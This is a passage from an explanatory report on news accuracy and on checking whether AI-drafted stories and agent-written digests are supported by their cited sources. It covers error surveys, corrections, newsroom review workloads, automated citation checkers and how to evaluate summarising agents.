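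In guidance from August 2023, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything that generative AI produces as unvetted source material, which a reporter still has to confirm. Reuters also requires its journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication, according to State of Digital Publishing.

### The lighter edit

Editors read most daily stories for sense, grammar, style and legal risk, and ask about anything that looks odd. An editor might notice that 18,000 is not a third less than 24,000, because both numbers are in the sentence, but couldn't tell from the story alone that Ruiz hadn't designed the repairs.

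In an essay in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, describes a survey of 155 American newspapers that his colleague John Russial published in 2009. Only half of the newsrooms always copy-edited the stories they posted online, and a quarter of the larger newspapers never did. *Accuracy In Journalism*, a research review, notes that many outlets responded to the faster news cycle by publishing stories before verifying them.

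Editing can also introduce errors. In March 2016 the magazine Wired corrected a story in which "Someone With Tiny Hands" had replaced Donald Trump's name. CJR's *‘A trillion trillion’* reproduces the magazine's explanation that the change came from a browser extension someone had been running during the edit. A checker who had approved the draft before the edit would have missed the change. Stories therefore need to be checked after editing, as do finished reports that deep research agents revise.

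### How often do sources find errors?

The standard way to measure newspaper accuracy dates from 1936, when Mitchell Charnley cut 1,000 articles out of three local newspapers and asked people named in them to look for mistakes. They found errors in 46%. Maier later repeated the exercise with 14 American newspapers, and Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, extended it to Europe:

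| Country | Sources who replied | Stories with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,287 of 4,800 | 48% |
| Switzerland | 504 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Italy | 154 of 1,000 | 52% |

The Italian figure is weak because so few people replied. Swiss newspapers may be less accurate than American ones, or Swiss sources may be stricter about what counts as an error. Porlezza and colleagues also suggest that editing may matter, since at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story, while reporters in Europe tend to review each other's work.

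The often-quoted figure from Maier's research, that about 60% of stories contain errors, includes what researchers call subjective errors, such as a missing fact or a sensational tone. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the American rate at 61% when subjective errors are counted and nearly half when they are not.

Most of the factual errors were small. American sources rated them 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). But misquotation was the most common type in the United States, affecting 21% of stories, so false quotations were a problem before language models.

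The 48% figure for newspapers includes misspelt names, whereas the EBU's finding that 20% of AI assistants' answers were significantly inaccurate counts only errors that could materially mislead a reader. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the assistants are more reliable than newspapers.

### Why a source's complaint is not a test of support

Maier's sources judged stories by what they knew about the events, not by what the reporter had been told. A driver will report a wrong age as an error even if the reporter copied it correctly from a police press release. Errors copied from press releases may be common. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2002 German study in which most factual errors in news agencies' reports were already in the press releases, and the agencies had generally handled the material accurately.

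Sources can also miss unsupported claims. A company spokesman may check his own quotation carefully but not know whether the paragraph about a rival is accurate. He also may not object to an invented claim if it is flattering.

Reporters and sources also disagree about what counts as an error. William Tillinghast, who surveyed both groups for a 1982 study, concluded that much of what people perceive as error is "a difference of opinion". Blankenburg found in 1970 that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally.

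In 1979, Kocher and Shaw proposed an alternative they called record comparison. The researcher chooses an official record in advance and compares the newspaper's account with it. This is close to a test of source faithfulness and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reporter, but it covers only facts that appear in such a record, which rules out much of what people tell reporters in interviews. In a separate Irish project from 2009, researchers fact-checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%).

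The surveys are old, and the European replies date from 2008. A newer study comes closer to measuring whether claims are supported, but it only compares AI-generated articles with human-written ones. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used detection software to classify newspaper articles. About 9% of new articles appeared to be wholly or partly AI-generated, and these were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims.

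A ratio of 8.2 could mean error rates of 1% and 8.2%, or of 10% and 82%, which would have very different consequences for readers. AI text was also more common in small local outlets, which may have fewer editors, so some of the difference could come from the outlets themselves.

### From an error to a correction

Maier next asked how many of the errors led to a correction. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 stories from ten newspapers and sent each to someone named in it. About 69% of these people replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

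Few flawed stories were corrected, partly because most sources didn't report the errors. Only 130 sources, about one in ten, said they had told the newspaper. But complaining made little difference. Those 130 complaints led to four corrections, a rate of 3.1%, compared with 1.7% for the other 1,090 flawed stories. Yet in surveys that Maier cites, most editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

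Many of the errors were too trivial for the sources to want a correction, so newspapers shouldn't be expected to correct every one. Still, if newspapers publish only one correction for about every 53 flawed stories, a large increase in AI errors might barely show in their corrections columns.

Newsrooms publish more corrections when they put more effort into correcting errors, as happened at CNET. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, according to Maier. The New York Times published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributes the increase to the newspaper asking readers to report mistakes.

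A corrections log is more useful to a newsroom than its published correction notices. For each error, editors can record the wrong claim, the right one, the stage at which the mistake entered and the check that should have caught it. If they find three wrong percentages in a month, they know to recalculate every percentage. Published notices rarely include this much detail. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reports that Bugeja and Peterson of Iowa State University found that only 30% of corrections included when the error happened, and very few included how.

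Maier says that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes, but he doesn't say by how much.

### When the draft comes from a model

Many newsrooms now depend on human review to catch a model's errors. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) found that four Norwegian newsrooms all required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly labelled. Managers at the newspapers Dagbladet and VG said their organisations needed to tolerate more errors while they experimented, but the manager at the broadcaster TV2 said that two or three errors in every AI-assisted story would not be acceptable.

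Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants known errors in AI drafts and counts how many of them professional editors catch. A newsroom could run one fairly cheaply. If its editors found 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a margin of error from about 67% to 89%.

The closest evidence concerns social media videos. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) studied five student journalists for 14 weeks as they used a GPT-4-based tool to turn articles into scripts. The students often rewrote about half of a script for accuracy and clarity. They also accepted meaningless phrases and overly positive language, as did experienced television journalists in a shorter study that only two completed. An editor reviewed every student video and published 16 of 26.

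Wang and colleagues think the journalists deferred to the tool because they were new to the format and saw AI as the expert. If so, an editor summarising a familiar kind of story might be more critical. But the reporters at the Sacramento Bee knew the format and the facts, and they still missed the mixed-up accounts. The video study also mainly covers poor writing, so we can't use it to estimate how often people catch unsupported claims.

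Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, also appears in other professions. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which people using ChatGPT on a difficult business task were about 20% less likely to recommend the right course, because many found its wrong analysis convincing. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes three studies by Shaw and Nave (2026), with 1,372 participants, in which people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong and still became more confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and consider it especially likely when the answer is fluent.

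None of these participants was an editor whose job was to find errors. The experiments are a reason to doubt that someone who approves a text has checked it, but they don't show how often an editor would miss errors.

For the same article, the Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Nearly every newsroom still regarded human oversight as its main safeguard, but several people said it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly of the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said that the middle managers who would have to oversee AI were already "super packed". Sannuta Raghu of the Indian news site Scroll said that staff had to go through AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", which was tiring them. Scroll now limits how much of this text they have to review.

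Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, worried that reviewers would skip the sources: "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets." Readers in a study that CJR describes also often looked only at which outlets an AI answer cited, and one reason they gave was that they trusted CNN.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption may tempt newsrooms that want to avoid the label to count a quick read as a review.

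### Minutes per story

Workload limits how much a reviewer can check. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. Most were rewrites of material from other sources, and he estimated that the reporter produced 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words an article.

At Fortune, the editor Nick Lichtenberg uses AI to draft stories from press releases and research notes. He has produced more than 600 AI-assisted stories, including seven on one Wednesday in February, according to a Wall Street Journal profile excerpted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*. If he produced 600 stories over about nine months, or 190 working days, he averaged just over three a day.

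| Workload | Stories a day | Minutes per story in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz, 8 October 2026 | 52 | 9 |
| Fortune, one Wednesday in February | 7 | 69 |
| Fortune, average | About 3 | About 150 |

These minutes have to cover finding the story, prompting the model and editing, as well as checking. If each article contains 15 claims and comparing a claim with its source takes a minute, the Quartz articles would need 13 hours of checking a day, which is more than one person's working day. Lichtenberg's seven stories would need an hour and three quarters.

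A minute per claim may be optimistic. Lichtenberg told the Reuters Institute that before AI he checked hundreds of statistics a day. If that means 300 in eight hours, each took about a minute and a half, although he was also editing dozens of stories.

The Quartz calculation is less certain than the Fortune one because Waugh's count covers a single day and other staff may share the work published under the byline. Even so, fully checking that day's articles would have required more than one and a half full-time employees.

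Averages can hide hurried stories. Lichtenberg's article about Disney's new chief executive took ten minutes to get online, according to the Journal, which would leave time to compare at most ten claims. In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, he describes "hyper-speed checking back and forth between different documents" to make sure numbers and quotations are right. So he does return to the sources, but he told the Journal that his process was less thorough than a magazine fact-checker's. He has also experienced "AI brain fry", mental fatigue from monitoring AI output.

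Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI* quotes a Fortune memo requiring human oversight "at every stage before publication". Lichtenberg says he is the last person to read every word. That satisfies the memo, but the person who commissioned the draft also does the final check.

AI saves far more time on writing than on checking. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* describes a test of AI tools on local government transcripts. People took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the tools took about a minute, but only about half the facts in the human summaries appeared in the AI ones. An editor would have to read the whole transcript to find what was missing, which would use up much of the time saved.

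### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, separate reporting from writing. Their advertisement for an *AI Rewrite Specialist* describes someone who uses AI to turn reporters' notes, quotes and other raw material into stories ready for publication. Joshua Newman took the job in January 2026. A story now goes through these steps:

1. A reporter gathers the facts and sends Newman the notes.
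2. Newman drafts the story with an in-house version of ChatGPT.
3. Newman and the reporter both check the draft, including the quotations.
4. Editors review it, and the reporter has the final say.

The editor, Chris Quinn, argues that this gives reporters more time for reporting. Business Report (2026) quotes his estimate that not having to write has given each of them an extra workday a week. Quinn says he doesn't intend to cut jobs or increase output. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR in *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that reporters still produce the same number of stories. She gave the example of Hannah Drown, who used the time to visit farmers and residents worried about a land deal in rural Ohio.

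The American Press Institute replied that Quinn had failed to explain to readers how AI improves the journalism. Drown's example partly answers this criticism, since an interview at someone's kitchen table can supply facts that no rewrite could. But the example doesn't show whether the articles represent her notes accurately.

The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man* quotes Quinn's assurance to readers: "We fact-check everything. Editors review it. Reporters get the final say." Atassi said that the model does invent things and that its most common errors are in quotations, but that no errors had reached publication.

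A strength of the design is that the reporter has the original notes, remembers the interviews, and has enough time to use both. If a reporter files five stories a week, an extra day amounts to about 96 minutes saved per story. Taking another 15 minutes to compare every claim with the notes would use less than a sixth of that time.

Atassi's claim of no published errors is much harder to accept as evidence. She made it about six weeks after Newman began, and Maier's research suggests that most people who find a mistake never tell the newspaper. An editor could test the claim by having someone outside the desk compare 100 published stories with the reporters' notes and recordings.

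### Which practices compare a claim with its source?

| Practice | What the person compares | Is this a test of support? |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the original document | The claim and the document | Yes |
| Calling the person named | The claim and that person's account | Yes, if that person was the source |
| Recalculating | A figure and the numbers behind it | Yes, if those numbers come from the source |
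| Finding a second source | The claim and other evidence | No. It tests whether the claim is true. |
| Annotating the copy | Nothing yet | No, but it shows the checker where to look |
| Copy-editing | The text and the rules of grammar and style | No |
| Approving the story | The text and what the editor already knows | Only if the editor opens the source |
| Keeping a corrections log | Past errors with one another | No, but it shows which checks to add |

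An independent checker can use any of these methods, so independence helps only if the checker also opens the sources. Calling people and recalculating can find different errors from rereading a document. Both can still miss errors, since the person called may misremember, and recalculating would not have caught CNET's $10,300 mistake.

Copy-editing improves the text but can leave it less well supported by its sources, for instance when an editor shortens a sentence by cutting a "may" or an attribution. This is a particular risk with AI drafts, which often seem finished because their grammar needs little work.

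A rule that a person must approve every story doesn't specify which of these checks the person should do. Newsrooms can tighten the rule by asking the reviewer to annotate each claim with the place in the source that supports it, as they can for quotations. An editor who has read only the draft couldn't do this.

Some newsrooms now use AI systems to fact-check as well as to research and write. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes examples in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. The checking system needs the original documents for the same reason a human checker does. If it receives only the draft and the research agent's notes, it can wrongly confirm that Ruiz designed the repairs, because the notes contain the same mistake as the draft.

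## Which automatic checks find unsupported claims, and how reliable are they?

An automatic checker can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the original documents. It checks the text one claim at a time and can misjudge any claim. It may reject a claim that the source supports (a false alarm), which wastes editors' time, or accept one that the source doesn't support (a miss), which then reaches readers.

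### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose an agent's digest says, "The port authority may close the Harley ferry in 2027, it said on Monday, and it has already cut 12 crew." The sentence cites the authority's press release. The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims. Here there are two, one about the closure and one about the crew.
2. Keep the qualifiers. "May" and "it said on Monday" belong with the first claim.
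3. Fetch the cited page.
4. Select the passages that bear on each claim, if the page is too long to use whole.
5. Run an entailment check on each claim and its passages.
6. Label the claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or absent.

If the splitter drops "may", the judge model receives the claim that the authority will close the ferry. The press release doesn't support that, so a faithful sentence fails the check. Conversely, if the digest had wrongly said "will", reducing the claim to "closure of the Harley ferry in 2027" would let the error pass. The splitter also has to replace "it" with "the port authority", because a claim that "it" cut 12 crew could match any organisation on the page.

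A checker that splits a text into claims can't assess any claim it fails to extract. In *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the claims that models extracted with those that human annotators had marked. In the setting the researchers chose, GPT-5 mini found 91% of the annotators' claims. GPT-5.2 found 96%, at about 17 times the cost.

### When the citation is a paragraph away

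Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker has to work out which source a claim relies on. DEER sorts claims into six classes, from A to F:

| Class | Where the support should be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a source cited in the sentence | Layered solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory, with a citation. |
| B | In a source cited elsewhere in the paragraph | The gain comes from layering different materials. |
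| C | In a source cited in an earlier paragraph | Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. |
| D and E | Nowhere outside the report, because the claim concerns its structure or internal content | The next chapter compares costs. |
| F | In no source that the checker can identify | The panels can withstand a category 4 hurricane. |

In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims in classes A to C had their own citation. For the rest, DEER uses a model to find the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and applies that sentence's citations to the claim, which raises the share of claims it can check to about 91%. The cited page still has to support the claim. A cruder method, which uses every citation from the surrounding sentences, found up to 93% of the right citations but also included many wrong ones.

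DEER doesn't send class F claims to the judge or include them in its factuality score, although they do lower a separate score for coverage. A news evaluator should count these claims as unsupported, because a claim without a citation can still be invented.

### Pages the checker cannot read

Some cited pages are behind paywalls or no longer exist. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that write investment reports, used a checker that first tried to extract the text of the cited page. If that failed, a model with web search looked for the source. Claims that still couldn't be checked, for instance because the link was too general or the page kept changing, went into a separate category.

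For Gemini's agent, 69.6% of claims had support, 17.3% did not appear in the cited source, and 13.1% could not be verified. Counting the unverifiable claims as failures, instead of putting them in a separate category, would raise the failure rate from 17.3% to 30.4%. Searching on the second attempt also carries a risk for news, because it may turn up a different version of an agency story from the one the agent used.

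Other checkers have the page but use only its beginning. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that this shortcut can make the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher. Their checker divides the whole passage into overlapping 600-character windows and accepts a claim if any window supports it.

Checking a source one window at a time can also cause errors. Evidence spread over two distant paragraphs may not fit into any single window, so the checker flags a supported claim as unsupported. A checker that accepts support from one window can also miss a denial in another. For example, if a news story reports an accusation in its second paragraph and says in its tenth that the police have withdrawn it, a summary that repeats only the accusation would pass.

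### Claims that need two sources

A claim that draws on two pages, like the earlier sentence about cycling, fails if the checker tests it against each page separately. The checker should combine the relevant passages before running the entailment check.

A checker can also miss unsupported claims when it combines passages. One page might say that a minister met a company on Monday, and another that the company won a contract on Tuesday. A checker that receives both could accept the claim that the meeting won the company the contract, although neither page says so. It therefore has to find support for the connection between the two events as well as for each event.

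Whether the source contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it matters less for passing or failing a summary than for repairing it. An editor can correct a contradicted claim from the source, but has to find another source for an absent one or delete it. This distinction is difficult for automated judges. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports an expert review of 99 verdicts from one judge, divided equally between supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. Agreement was lowest for "refuted", where the expert and the judge often differed over whether the evidence contradicted the claim or merely didn't mention it.

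### DeepTRACE's two matrices

Most checkers compare a claim only with the pages it cites. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists. One matrix records which statements cite which sources, and another records which sources support which statements. For a short digest, a single table can hold both:

| Claim | Newspaper report | Council minutes |
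|---|---|---|
| The council voted 5–4 to study a rise. | Cited, and supports it | Cited, and supports it |
| The mayor abstained. | Cited, but doesn't support it | Not cited, but supports it |
| The rise starts in June. | Not cited, and doesn't support it | Cited, but doesn't support it |

Two of the four citations support their claims, so citation accuracy, DeepTRACE's name for precision, is 2/4. The sources support the claims in three places and the digest cites two of these, so "citation thoroughness" is 2/3. One claim in three has no support in any of the sources. An editor can use the table to change the link for the mayor's abstention and delete the date in June. A checker that looked only at the cited pages would have failed both claims without showing that another source supports the abstention.

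Checking every statement against every listed source takes many more checks than checking only the citations. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged 142 statements and 18 sources in August 2025, which makes about 2,600 pairs, compared with about 200 citations. The share of statements relevant to the question that had no support in any listed source was 12.5% for GPT-5's agent, 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58% in the same table.

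Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of the judge's support checks. The correlation between their results and the judge's was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect, so small differences between agents mean little. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of web addresses they couldn't read, some of which may have supported statements they counted as unsupported.

### Numbers, dates and who did what

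In an entailment check, a judge decides whether the source supports a passage as a whole, so the judge may overlook a small error if the rest of the passage matches. Narrower checks test one detail at a time.

A number check extracts the figures and recalculates any percentage, difference or total. It also has to record what each figure counts. A label such as "recorded" or "studied" beside each number would have exposed ChatGPT's mistake about the 219 extreme weather events. The extra work is worthwhile because numbers featured in about four fifths of the claims that Haque and colleagues checked, and all four agents did worse on numeric claims than on descriptive ones. Sources supported 73.7% of the numeric claims made by Perplexity's agent and 88.7% of its descriptive claims.

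A date check compares the date of the event with the publication dates of the source and the digest. It can flag a present-tense statement based on an old page, such as Politico's sentence about the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade. It can also flag text that describes a future event as past.

The third check reduces the claim and the source each to a subject, an action and an object, then compares them. In the Hoodline case, the source becomes "district attorney's office – charged – local man" and the article becomes "district attorney's office – charged – district attorney". The objects differ, so the claim fails. But a model usually extracts these parts, and if it receives the post without its line break, it may repeat Hoodline's mistake.

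### How often do judge models agree with people?

Goo and colleagues compared five checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages. Two other papers from 2026 also reported errors in both directions. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* compared judges with a person on 101 claims. *Beyond Case Law* compared a judge with people who graded answers to legal questions, a related task that doesn't test citations.

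| Judge | What it judged | Bad items accepted | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claims in AI search answers | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | The same | 2% | 5–9% |
| The judge in *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Scientific claims | 8% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model | The same | 3% | 75% |
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | The same | 46% | 10% |

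All but the last judge were stricter than the people. That suits a newsroom able to review false alarms, but it makes an agent look worse than it is. The comparison also depends on how strict the person is. A second annotator in the audit of AI search accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, apparently because the model applied a stricter rule against overstatement.

The choice of checker can change an agent's score severalfold. When Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the checkers agreed well about which citations had support but poorly about which to flag. One checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. Published rates are comparable only if they come from the same checker and procedure.

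A judge's error rates also change with the material. On the scientific claims, DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the good pairs. At that rate, it would have flagged most of the citations in the AI-written answers, but it flagged only about 18%. An evaluator therefore needs labelled examples of the same kind of text to correct a measured rate for the judge's errors.

Summary scores can hide all this. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight judges on 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report. The researchers had deliberately altered about 60% of the report's claims, and only 18.4% of the pairs passed as supported. Their main score, F1, combines the share of a judge's approvals that are right with the share of good citations that it approves. On support, the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, too close to rank them. The most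 expensive judge cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

Two judges with the same F1 can behave very differently. Suppose 115 of the 624 citations are good and 509 are bad:

| | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 23 of 115 (20%) | 46 of 509 (9%) | 0.73 |
| Strict judge | 46 of 115 (40%) | 6 of 509 (1%) | 0.73 |

The lenient judge accepts almost eight times as many bad citations as the stricter one. Leung and colleagues found real differences of this kind between judges with similar scores.

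High agreement may also mean that the sample was easy. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which had a judge classify citations, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 between the judge and the majority of three people. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 for a judge that assessed whether legal sources existed, applied and were represented faithfully in the text. The eight judges in the test with altered claims reached only 0.58 to 0.70 on whether claims were supported. DEER's judge classified 77.0% of 100 claims correctly, but people had labelled 82 of those claims supported and only five unsupported. A judge that approved every claim would have scored at least 82% while missing all the unsupported ones.

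Disagreement between judges helps find hard cases. Leung and colleagues used six models to help label their 624 pairs, and the models disagreed about whether the claim was supported in 115 of them. On those pairs, no model matched the human reviewer's final label more than 67% of the time. A newsroom could run two or three judges and have an editor look at the claims they disagree on, although the judges may all make the same mistake.

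### The legal benchmark

Lawyers face a similar problem, because AI tools invent court cases and misquote real ones. In June 2026, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, published a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts. Most were excerpts from real court briefs, and half of these contained errors that the researchers had planted. Agents searched the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, to find the errors. These are the shares that two of them found:

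| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |
| One or two words of a quotation are wrong | 95% | 72% |
| The text misdescribes the ruling | 83% | 66% |

Non-existent cases were the easiest errors to find, just as invented web addresses are the easiest to find in news, while errors that require reading the source were harder. Claude Code missed more than a quarter of the altered quotations, although a simple text search would find all of them if the full opinion were available.

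Across all error types, the GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right, so it raised about three false alarms for every two real errors it found. Claude Code found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right, or about one false alarm for every three real errors it found. In text with fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of both agents' flags.

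Some false alarms came from missing documents. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find, often because they used a commercial database's numbering. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. A news checker should do the same when an article is paywalled, and report "could not check" if it finds nothing.

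Without a reliable source to check against, models can do worse than chance at judging whether references are valid. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, with web search switched on, on 100 academic references. Half were valid, so guessing would have scored 50%, but the models averaged 38%. The best model scored 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

### Limiting what slips through

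No checker is reliable enough to trust outright. To limit the effect of checker errors, Goo and colleagues published a guard in July 2026 that lets a user choose what share of unsupported citations to catch, say 90%, and then sets the checker's threshold to achieve it.

The checker scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim, and the guard flags every citation that scores at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, people collect citations they have judged unsupported. If there are 99, the guard uses the 90th lowest score as the threshold. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to rank in any of the 100 possible places among the 99, and in 90 of those places its score is at or below the threshold, so the guard has a 90% chance of flagging it.

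In general, with n labelled citations and a permitted slip-through rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

> k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The method, called split conformal prediction, doesn't require an accurate checker. A poor checker gives many bad citations high scores, which pushes the threshold up, so the guard also flags many good citations and the user has more to review.

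The guarantee depends on the new unsupported citations resembling the labelled ones, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pile. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Goo and colleagues tested a guard where this assumption failed. They set the threshold using passages that were easy to reject because they came from the right research paper but didn't contain the answer. On 71 harder cases, in which the passage was about the claim's subject but didn't support it, the guard caught only 37% instead of 90%.

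Setting the threshold on the harder cases restored the 90%, but the guard then flagged about 46% of all citations in the AI-written answers, compared with about 3% to 6%, depending on the system, under the easy threshold. News errors are often the harder kind, where the citation points to the right article but the claim is wrong, so a newsroom should expect a flagging rate closer to 46% unless it has a better checker.

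Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the share of unsupported citations caught, so the number missed depends on how many there are. A 90% guard will miss about five if 50 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and about 20 if 200 are. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples, so the rate can be lower with a particular set.

The recommended way to adapt the guard to a new setting is to label at least 200 citations that it has flagged. This could undermine the guarantee, because unsupported citations that the checker scored too highly to flag would never enter the sample. Labelling a random sample of all citations would avoid the problem but take longer. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them means labelling about 4,000 citations.

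### Five newsroom failures and eight checks

The table below considers how eight checks would apply to five failures: Quakebot's earthquake report, CNET's figure of $10,300 in interest, Hoodline's accusation against a prosecutor, Ars Technica's invented quotations, and the Politico tool's answer about a guild on which it could have had no source. The table is the author's analysis of the published accounts; nobody ran these checks on the stories.

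| Failure | Format | Link | Freshness | Relevance | Entailment | Exact quote match | Recomputation | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1925 earthquake dated 2025 | Missed. The story was complete. | Sometimes. The USGS website never listed the earthquake, but the alert was an email. | Sometimes. The rule must reject future dates. | Missed. The alert was about this earthquake. | Sometimes. The judge must compare the dates. | Missed. The error wasn't in a quotation. | Missed. The magnitude was copied correctly. | Caught. Nobody had felt it. |
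| A wrong interest calculation | Missed. The article looked complete. | Missed. A working link doesn't test a sum. | Missed. The formula doesn't age. | Missed. Any page on compound interest would pass. | Sometimes. The page must separate interest from the balance. | Missed. The error wasn't in a quotation. | Sometimes. The check must subtract the deposit. | Caught. A savings calculator would show $300. |
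| A prosecutor presented as the accused | Missed. The article named its source. | Missed. The official post was real. | Missed. The post was recent. | Missed. The post was about the same charges. | Sometimes. A lost line break could mislead the judge too. | Missed. The error wasn't in a quotation. | Missed. There was nothing to calculate. | Caught. A search for the prosecutor's name would settle it. |
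| An invented quotation | Missed. The quotation marks were in place. | Missed. The blog post was online. | Missed. The post was days old. | Missed. The post was about the dispute. | Sometimes. A good paraphrase would pass. | Caught. The words weren't in the post. | Missed. There was nothing to calculate. | Sometimes. The speaker can deny it, but other outlets may repeat it. |
| A source never supplied | Sometimes. The rule must require a citation for every claim. | Missed. A page about the real bill would open. | Missed. That page could be new. | Missed. That page would be on the right subject. | Caught. No page could show the guild lobbying. | Missed. The error wasn't in a quotation. | Missed. There was nothing to calculate. | Sometimes. Finding no trace of a small group is weak evidence. |

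Format, link, freshness and relevance checks don't reliably catch any of the five failures in the table. An entailment check may catch any of them, but is certain to catch only the guild failure. Combining entailment, exact quote match and a second source catches all five.

Checking against a second source does best, catching three failures, but this partly reflects which errors become public. These stories came to light because outsiders could show they were false. A second source would help much less with a true claim that has the wrong citation, because it would confirm the claim and leave the citation uncorrected.

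## How should an agent that summarises news be evaluated?

An evaluation of a news agent should report several scores, because a single total can hide poor sourcing. In the CompareDR benchmark, Wu and colleagues gave Claude's research agent 66.9 points out of 100 and MiniMax's agent 64.5. On evidence alone, the gap between them was almost nine points. A publisher needs at least six figures:

| Measure | How to score it | Why it needs its own line |
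|---|---|---|
| Support | Share of claims that their cited sources fully support. An uncited claim fails. | No other line measures source faithfulness. |
| Truth | Share of claims that independent evidence confirms | A faithful digest can repeat a source's mistake. |
| Serious errors | Unsupported claims per 1,000 that could harm someone | An average counts a false murder charge the same as a misspelt street. |
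| Coverage | Share of the important points that the digest includes | An agent can avoid errors by writing very little. |
| Surface metrics | Pass rates for format, links and freshness | Working links barely predict support. |
| Could not check | Share of claims whose sources the checker could not read | These claims have neither passed nor failed. |

Scoring individual claims instead of whole texts lets evaluators compare a three-line summary with a long podcast script. The support score is citation recall, and evaluators can report citation precision with it to expose an agent that pads its text with useless links.

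### Support and truth

CompareDR's checker judges whether the cited article supports a claim before it searches for other evidence on whether the claim is true. This order is sensible because a checker that has already found confirmation elsewhere might wrongly accept the cited article as support.

The two verdicts also call for different repairs. A true claim with the wrong citation needs a new link. If a claim is false but its source supports it, the agent chose a bad source. A claim that fails both tests must be removed.

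Asking people which digest they prefer is a poor substitute for checking digests against their sources. CompareDR's automated judge agreed with a human reviewer on the better report in 69 of 80 pairs, with or without the results of the source checks, but on which report had better evidence in only 47. One person reviewed all the pairs, so some of the disagreement may reflect that reviewer's own standards.

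### Weighting errors by harm

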